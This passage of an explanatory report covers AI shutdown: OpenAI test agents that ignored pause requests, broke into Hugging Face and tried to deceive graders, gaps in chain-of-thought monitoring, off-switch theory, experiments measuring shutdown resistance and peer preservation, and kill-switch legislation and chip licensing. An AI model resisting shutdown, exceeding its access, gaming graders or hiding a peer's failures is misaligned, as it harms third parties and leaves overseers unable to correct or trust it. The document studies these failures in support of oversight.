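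Asking the agents to stop would have been much less reliable. They sometimes asked one another to wait, but only some did. In a message that OpenAI published, one agent complained, "They ignored our pause requests." Some agents refused to take part because they considered the activity unethical. Their refusals are encouraging, but enough agents carried on to complete the intrusion.

Many agents had tasks with no natural stopping point. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An agent that works until it succeeds will keep going if the task is impossible, much as Knight's Power Peg kept trading. OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken. That may reduce the number of emergencies, but it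 relies on the model's behavior, so operators still need a way to stop a model that does not behave as trained.

Most of what is known about the halt comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that ended six days before the runs stopped. OpenAI's timeline mentions no agent interfering with the halt once it had begun, but an outside review of the days after 13 July would be stronger evidence.

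### The monitors that were not running

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI had automated monitors that checked this text for signs of trouble. The monitors covered many of its main training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the tests involved in this incident.

OpenAI had also left out the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The tests ran without the products' usual instructions and without a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. As at Chernobyl, people had switched off some protections for a test,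 but here the protections would probably have helped.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often described in plain words what they were doing. But the company improved its monitors during the investigation using what it had learned about this incident, and they may do worse on one their designers have not studied.

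The estimate also covers only the alert. The staff received a warning on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue, so another day's notice would have helped only if they had responded differently.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also miss its real motivations or goals. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited research by Anthropic and others which found that the chain of thought does not always reflect them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. In this incident, some agents tried to deceive the automated graders that scored their work, but they discussed it openly in their reasoning. OpenAI found that none of the tampering it observed had altered the records its monitors would see.

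### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

After the incident, OpenAI changed the rule for deciding when to stop. Its monitors should now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, the people on call then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the training run or test.

In June the staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. Knight's staff had no instruction of this kind. If OpenAI's estimate of more than a day's warning is right, a pause after 30 minutes would have left at least 23 hours to spare.

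How much the rule disrupts work depends on the number of false alarms. If a monitor reads a million task attempts a day and wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 100,000, staff will get ten false alarms a day. If they can clear nine of those within half an hour, they will have to make one unnecessary pause. If the monitor is wrong ten times as often, they will face 100 false alarms and ten unnecessary pauses a day. Staff may then start clearing alerts without checking them properly, or change the settings so that fewer count as severe. The rule therefore needs an accurate monitor as well as willing staff.

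Someone also has to answer the alert. OpenAI said it was developing a way to end tests automatically if the people on call do not respond soon enough, and that it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. This resembles a keep-alive signal because the test would stop if staff did not respond. But the countdown starts only when a monitor raises an alarm, so if the monitor misses a problem, the test will keep running.

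On a larger scale, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune reported that this pause lasted two weeks. On 26 August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

### What OpenAI found and changed in the autumn

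In September OpenAI reported that the problem went beyond Hugging Face. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company had first treated the intrusion mainly as a security matter. It later understood that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. OpenAI still considered the intrusion the most severe case it had found. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company had notified dozens of outside parties about unwanted activity by its models during training and testing. Its review was still going on two months after it had stopped the runs.

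On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads", on its *Safety* page. In its August report, the company had promised tools that would let responders find and halt tests by the type of work, agent or task. Such a tool could help with searches like the one that took until 29 July, if every running copy appears in it. It could also make the decision to shut down easier, because people hesitate less to stop one group of agents than a whole research program.

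OpenAI described its wider safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company concluded that isolated test environments alone could not contain highly capable models, so it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that models are trained without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if a monitor detects a model getting online. For research work, the company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

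Thirty-five seconds, counted from the order to stop, is fast enough for most of what happened in July, when the agents took days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems. That excludes the time before the order. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In June, staff received an alert and did not order a stop.

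## Tests of whether AI models allow shutdown

Anthropic and OpenAI stopped their models in 2026 without needing the models' cooperation. But an agent might ignore a request to stop, or use tools to interfere with a shutdown before it takes effect. Theorists have worked out when an agent would have a reason to interfere, and researchers have tested how often existing models interfere.

### When a robot should leave the switch alone

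Russell's coffee robot gains by disabling its switch because it is certain that only the coffee matters. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave the robot the goal of doing what a person wants, but left it unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, who knows U. The robot knows only how likely each possible value of U is.

The robot can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth the average of U, written E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off. A sensible person will allow the action if U is above zero and press the switch if it is below, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

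E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is never worse than deciding alone, because the person can choose differently in good and bad cases, while a robot that decides alone has to make one choice for all of them. Waiting is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action in the bad case.

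That assumes the person never makes a mistake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a formula for people who do. If the person wrongly blocks a good action or wrongly allows a bad one with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This falls below 0 when e exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. The robot would then switch itself off instead of asking, which is inconvenient but harmless.

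The more confident a robot is that its action is good, the less human error it tolerates before bypassing the person. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, where e is the person's error rate, so the robot bypasses anyone who errs more than about 18% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it bypasses anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. This is sometimes the right behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot with unjustified confidence would treat its operators the same way. Making the robot extremely unsure does not solve the problem, because it then becomes much less useful.

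The result also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise argues that the robot's deference depends on both where it gets its information and how well it judges its own uncertainty.

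The person also has to know enough to decide well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the AI see different things, and finds that this can give the AI new reasons to disable its switch. An AI can always safely defer to a perfectly rational person who knows everything relevant. Knight's staff did not know everything relevant, because their monitoring tool lagged behind the market.

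*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) set a stricter standard. An agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proved that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to influence the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Roughly, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent the press, and one that expects to do better by shutting down will try to cause it.

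Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objected that the theorem describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would like to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may take a request to shut down as a sign that something is badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may comply for that reason alone. This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a prediction, but it is reassuring only if the agent does care, which nobody can determine by inspecting a trained model's parameters.

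### Agents that want to be off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) proposed making shutdown an AI's only final goal, then putting obstacles in the AI's way. People would remove the obstacles once it had done useful work.

One proposal gives an AI the goal of being shut down and puts the shutdown button in a safe that it could open only by hacking. The AI has to earn its shutdown by working unless it learns to hack, in which case it will open the safe and turn itself off. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer adds a second barrier. The AI sits in a weak enclosure inside a strong one, with the button between them, so it will find the button if it breaks out of the weak enclosure.

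The risk is that such an AI will behave badly so that people turn it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could make bad behavior a less effective way to get shut down than doing the work, for example by slowing the AI almost to a halt instead of switching it off at once. If the designers get this wrong, the AI at least ends up off and they can try again. That is reassuring only if the bad behavior does little damage before someone shuts the AI down.

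Training could also give an AI a slightly different goal. The AI might come to value pressing the button rather than the shutdown that follows, and so have a reason to disconnect the button before pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that an agent might learn to value the steps toward shutdown for their own sake, and stay on to keep taking them. Goldstein and Robinson mention a worse case, in which an AI regards all its copies as itself and does enormous damage to make sure they are all off.

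Conitzer also worries that if the AI keeps shutting itself down, its owners may restart it each time behind a stronger barrier, until the barrier is too strong to work as a safeguard. They would then have failed at the last of the five steps, keeping the machine stopped.

A milder approach is to train agents to be indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which small agents learned this in simple grid games and still performed nearly as well as possible in whatever time they had. The drawback is that such an agent will not try to keep running even when a longer run would be far more useful to its owner.

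### The Palisade experiments

Nobody has trained today's large models to be the ideal agents in these theories, so researchers have to test how the models behave. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, run for the nonprofit Palisade Research. The researchers gave each model a series of simple math problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. According to Thorstad, the researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

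Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about how to treat it. Schlatter and colleagues also name Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that sometimes resisted. The news site Ukranews counted eight of the thirteen models tested as resisting at least once in 1,000 trials, and six as still doing so after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 and the older Grok 3 were among the models that usually allowed it. Even a model that never resisted in 1,000 trials could have a true resistance rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million shutdowns.

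The wording of the instruction made a large difference. When the user's message told the model to allow the shutdown, GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished lowered its rate only to 67%. Telling it that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2%.

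The position of the instruction also mattered. Developers can put standing rules in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message and should normally give more weight. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was placed there. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite being explicitly told not to. This is awkward for developers, because a company that wanted all its agents to accept shutdown would naturally put the rule in the system prompt.

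In Palisade Research's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room with a shutdown button. The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate in simulation but did not eliminate it. With only ten trials, the true rate for the real robot could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

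### Finishing the quiz or staying alive

One explanation is that the models had learned to finish tasks. Developers reward them in training for correct answers to math and programming problems, so a model may learn to get around whatever stands between it and the answer. It could therefore resist shutdown without any wish to survive, like the robot in Russell's example that is sent to fetch coffee.

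In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team blamed unclear instructions. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. It often interpreted the shutdown warning as part of the puzzle. One team member compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and the player wonders whether the real test is to get around the announcement.

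Gemini, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, stopped resisting when the team made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small replication in which o4-mini resisted under Palisade's prompts but complied in all 100 trials under instructions like DeepMind's.

Palisade had also tried clarifying the instructions. It replied that this lowers resistance but "often does not eliminate it", according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. The two groups' results are compatible, because DeepMind's instructions were more detailed than Palisade's and the three models it tested did not include Grok 4, which resisted shutdown most in Palisade's experiments.

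The evidence that models resist shutdown to preserve themselves is weaker. CleanTechnica (2025) reported Palisade's finding that models were far more likely to disobey when told "you will never run again". But Thorstad notes that in DeepMind's tests, the models stopped resisting when they learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A strong drive to survive should have made them resist more. DeepMind's team did not rule out a weaker drive, and said this experiment was a poor way to look for one.

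A commenter on DeepMind's write-up argued that the distinction matters less than it seems. A model that infers that a shutdown would get in the way of its task is already doing the reasoning people worry about, and it could reach the same conclusion for almost any task. The commenter added that an instruction fixes one bad behavior at a time, and nobody can list them all in advance. A team member answered that a model that reliably obeys a written limit is much safer than one with lasting goals of its own, because people can choose the limit.

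The team member is right about what the experiment shows, and unclear instructions and a tendency to finish tasks probably explain most of the result. That is still a problem for anyone who needs to stop an agent, because people in an emergency do not write careful prompts. Summer Yue's messages to her email agent, for example, were a few words long.

### Are the tests too artificial?

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Palisade's study that future AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. No model's actions threatened significant harm, the study used a single task, the resistance came largely from Grok 4, and clearer instructions could remove it. The first reason is the most important, because a model that carries on with a math quiz may have no reason to think anyone minds, and it might behave differently if its operator explained that people were in danger.

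The point about Grok 4 is weaker. It holds when the instruction is in the user's message, but o3 and GPT-5 also resisted shutdown in most trials without an instruction.

Google DeepMind raised a similar doubt in March 2026 about tests in which models schemed to avoid their own shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that DeepMind found the scheming came largely from prompts stressing how important the model's goal was. Without such language, the models almost never schemed, and businesses hardly ever use it in their prompts.

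Developers also run agents in artificial tests, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage during one. They therefore need to know how a model responds to attempts to stop it, both in tests and in business use.

### Protecting other models

In 2026 researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses found that models would also protect each other from shutdown, which the researchers called peer preservation. Kahn reports that they gave seven models jobs, such as grading another AI's work, where doing the job properly would get the other AI shut down. The prompts contained no instruction to prevent the shutdown and no emphasis on the importance of a goal. All seven models protected the other AI at significant rates.

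Gemini 3 Flash protected another AI from shutdown in 99.7% of trials in one scenario when the two had worked well together before, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in up to 97% of trials in another. The models also protected AIs that had been uncooperative, but less often. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was unusually open about protecting other AIs, and refused some of the tasks as unethical. The presence of another AI also affected how models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro resisted it 31% of the time on average when it knew of a peer, and 1% of the time when it did not.

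A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of these effects in five models but not always their size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, a difference that chance alone could explain with 50 trials per condition. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points, and when the original researchers reran their own test on it, their results also differed from their earlier ones. Google may have changed the model between the tests. If so, a published rate for a hosted model can become outdated without anyone outside the company knowing.

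Increasing the models' reasoning effort did not have a consistent effect either. It raised the rate for Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

The original researchers suggested that the models' motive was "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or perhaps AI solidarity, Fortune (2026) reported. The replication makes solidarity less likely, because the four models it tested were about as protective of a human employee who would lose their job over a bad grade as they were of another AI. Sympathy for a colleague is a less sinister motive, but it still makes an AI a bad supervisor if it leads the AI to hide the colleague's failures. Companies increasingly use AI agents to supervise other agents, and the people in charge may never learn from such a supervisor that an agent needs to be stopped.

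### Newer models at ordinary work

The widest test of recent models, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), took records of agents doing programming and other computer work, inserted a request to stop at various points, and recorded what each model did next. It tested seven models with six requests, 63,000 times in all. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator.

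Biyani and colleagues counted a model as failing if it refused, postponed the shutdown or kept working. The overall failure rate was 0.8% on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. These rates are far below Palisade's, but Biyani and colleagues tested whether a model obeys a request to shut down, while Palisade tested whether it interferes with a shutdown that is already due to happen. The difference between Grok 4's 72% in Palisade's tests and Grok 4.6's 0.4% in the later ones therefore does not measure progress.

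Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid the request to stop in a file or database the model was reading, where an attacker might put it. In that last test, the model should not stop. The results for the command-line tasks were as follows.

| Model | Ignored a real request, signature check available | Ignored a real request, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
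|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Obedience alone is a poor measure of whether a model handles shutdown well, because without a way to check who is asking, a model that stops readily for its operator tends to stop for an attacker too. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost every real request and most of the planted ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests, but also almost a quarter of the real ones. With the signature check, Fable 5 obeyed every real request on these tasks.

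The reasons the models gave support more than one of the explanations for Palisade's results. In 39% of failures on the command-line tasks, the model remarked that the request looked suspicious, and in 22% it said that the task came first. On the software repairs, models were generally more likely to carry on when the request came late, and some said that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop immediately, it took this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

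In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request's signature and learned that the request was genuine. Some failures may have been mistakes, since in 18.5% of them the model agreed to stop but picked the reply that meant "postpone".

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Outside judges found the developer sessions significantly harder to identify as tests than the standard benchmark tasks. In those sessions, Qwen failed to comply 6.1% of the time, Kimi 1.8% and DeepSeek 1.7%, while the other four models always complied.

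## The AI Kill Switch Act and other proposals for an off switch

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models, whether or not the models obey a request to stop. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill was not a response to that incident and is poorly suited to it. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before the break-in was public.

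### What companies would have to do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing. A company must comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems used only for personal, academic or noncommercial purposes are exempt.

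The revenue test could leave out the newest models. If it applies to each system separately, as the wording suggests, a company that released a model in January 2027 would not have to comply before 2028, and by then it might have replaced the model. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could correct this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

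The department would also write rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says that companies would also have to be able to "throttle" their systems. In the bill itself, throttling is only one of several measures that DHS must consider requiring. The response would be graduated according to how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

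Slowing a model is useful when staff are unsure what is wrong. An agent running at a tenth of its speed takes ten hours to do an hour's damage, and customers keep some service. Going back to an earlier version is riskier, as Knight Capital found, unless the company has checked that its other systems still work with that version.

### Who could order a shutdown

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

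- An AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires harm, so the secretary could step in early. But the others could include many small events. Under a literal reading of the bill, an agent deleting its user's email after being told to wait might count as a loss of control. The bill also doesn't specify whether a model is interfering if it ignores a request to stop and carries on with its task, as some did in the ShutdownMod tests.

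A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Officials could still learn from the incident, but the report would often arrive too late for them to stop it. OpenAI's agents, for example, did most of their damage to Hugging Face in three days. The secretary could act before receiving the company's report, but only after learning of the problem from another source.

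After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's parameters and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then have to verify this, for example by inspecting the site. This check is one of the bill's best provisions, because a company may wrongly believe it has stopped every copy, as OpenAI did in July. However, the bill sets no time limit for the shutdown and does not require companies to rehearse it.

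The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The maximum fine for defying an order comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model would give up more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines. The government could also sue, and a court order would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

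The bill offers the kind of transparent legal process that Anthropic asked for in June. It probably would not have applied then, because officials were worried about a way around a model's safeguards and had not alleged any of the four kinds of incident. It would also leave in place the export powers that officials apparently used.

### Open weights, tests and monitoring

A developer that only publishes a model's parameters for others to download would probably not have to comply, because it does not run the model as a service. If it also hosted the model for paying customers, it might have to be able to shut down that service, but copies that others had downloaded would keep running. DHS must consider how developers release their parameters when it updates the definitions, so it could bring more developers under the law, but it could not give them a way to stop copies on other people's computers.

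In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu argues that hosted models are an urgent problem, saying that "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers keep the parameters private, are already hacking other companies. That is a good reason to start with hosted models, but a kill switch for them would still not reach an open-weight model with the same skills.

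The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and an unreleased model has no revenue to count toward the $500 million.

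Companies should look for dangerous behavior, and without the exclusion they might look less hard, because they would have to report everything they found. Congress could keep the exclusion and still cover any test whose effects reach someone else's computers.

The bill requires a switch but no monitoring, so a company could comply and still not know when to use it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of the 40 every time. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which might help with this problem.

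### The politics of a switch

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It would have a better chance then, since Democrats will control the House and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post there.

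In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, planned to introduce his own kill switch bill in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). There was no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills, including one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence.

President Trump has spoken in favor of an off switch at least twice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), he answered "there should be" when asked on Fox Business in April whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch. In September he said that people would always have something to stop a robot: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." He has not explained what the gear would be. The same month he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a hoax.

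Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in September that kill switches might have to become mandatory, a rule that would also apply to his own company. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the journalist Peter Hall writes that the remark came in a week when a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction and the company's chief executive had called for slower progress.

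### California, Europe and Britain

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill known as SB 1047. Before training a large model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down. They would also have had to write down when they would do so, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not require. The shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it too would have left a gap for open-weight models.

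Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Lieu and Moran's bill uses the same threshold as SB 1047, $100 million in computing costs, so his objection applies to it too, though it is a stronger objection to the threshold than to the switch.

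The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems by their use. Article 14 covers "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or controlling a power supply. The people overseeing such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The American bill does not require a safe state, though DHS would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The European rule is designed for an operator who stops one application, and would do less about a model that thousands of applications share.

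In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament tried to add a kill switch to a cybersecurity bill. An amendment from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called his version a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

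The government rejected the idea on 11 September. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson argued that blocking access in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing the models elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who agreed that switching off access "will do little to protect you".

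That is true of a model running in California, but the amendment would also apply to an AI running in a British data center, which a minister could stop if the owner refused to. A-Team Insight points out that an AI service may depend on several companies in several countries, so a domestic order might shut down one part while the rest kept running, or disable services that had nothing to do with the incident. Officials would need to know beforehand which services depend on which data center.

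### Chips that need a license

Rules for chips might cover the copies that a law about companies cannot reach. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid operating license. In a scheme like this, an authority issues each license for a limited time and signs it with a secret digital key. The chip can check the signature without storing the key, and it stops working when the license expires.

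A license is a keep-alive signal, so even a chip that someone had hidden or disconnected from the internet would stop once its license expired. The delay depends on how long each license lasts. If the authority stops renewing 30-day licenses, the chips will keep running for 15 days on average. Mark Nitzberg, who runs a center for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip in a data center should need a new message every minute.

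Licenses that short would stop a runaway AI quickly, but they would also make every chip depend on the licensing service. A service that works 99.99% of the time is still down for about 53 minutes a year. With one-minute licenses, a two-minute failure would stop every licensed chip in the world.

The license would also apply to the chip, not a particular program. To stop one model, the authority would have to know which chips were running it, and everything else on those chips would stop too. Chips already in use would be unaffected unless their makers could add the mechanism later. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they need better protection against attack and that countries would have to coordinate to put them in all cutting-edge AI chips.

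Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejects the idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The post compares them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users did not trust it. A kill switch would likewise give attackers a single point from which to disable many machines. Nvidia's processors are also in medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

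Nvidia also had commercial reasons to say this, since customers who suspect that a foreign government can switch off its chips may buy different ones. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* reports that some American lawmakers wanted controls in the company's chips, while Chinese officials alleged that the chips already had them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, replies that hardware shutoffs are "entirely feasible". It says AI chips already have the kind of security features that let people remotely shut down a lost iPhone, and that it has built a prototype. Nvidia's post had already rejected the phone comparison, arguing that phone owners choose to use that feature and control it.

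Nvidia's strongest objection is to secret switches, so it would not apply to a license that every buyer knows about. Licensing could also be limited to data-center chips, which would leave out most medical scanners. But the single point of failure would remain. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep a forbidden system running, and anyone who disabled the licensing service could stop the legitimate ones. Designers could reduce the risk from a stolen key by requiring several organizations to sign each license, but losing one of them might then block every renewal. A prototype shows that a switch can work, but it doesn't show that the switch would withstand an AI as good at finding security flaws as the institute says Anthropic's Mythos is.

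### The price of using it

Requiring companies to be able to shut down their own models creates less new danger than putting a switch in every chip, because an intruder who could operate a company's shutdown controls could probably do a lot of damage on its servers anyway. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) ridicules the bill as inspired by science fiction in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its servers and locks out its operators. That would defeat a switch that needed a password, but staff could still cut the power to the building.

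Governments might also misuse a switch, or use it with little thought for people abroad. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* notes that the American order in June cut off British users of Anthropic's newest models without warning. In a survey by Proton, 74% of respondents in Britain and Europe worried about losing access to cloud services in this way, though Proton sells European alternatives to American services. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a proportionate response and a report to Congress. It would let the company appeal, but its customers would get only a notice.

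Shutting down an AI that many people rely on would itself do harm. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that the costs would be "enormous", because legitimate work that depends on the same computing power would also stop. RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), which carries his remarks, mentions health care, public administration and business among the services at risk. By the same calculation as for Knight Capital, if a shutdown would do twice as much harm because more hospitals use a model, officials have to be twice as sure of the danger to justify it.

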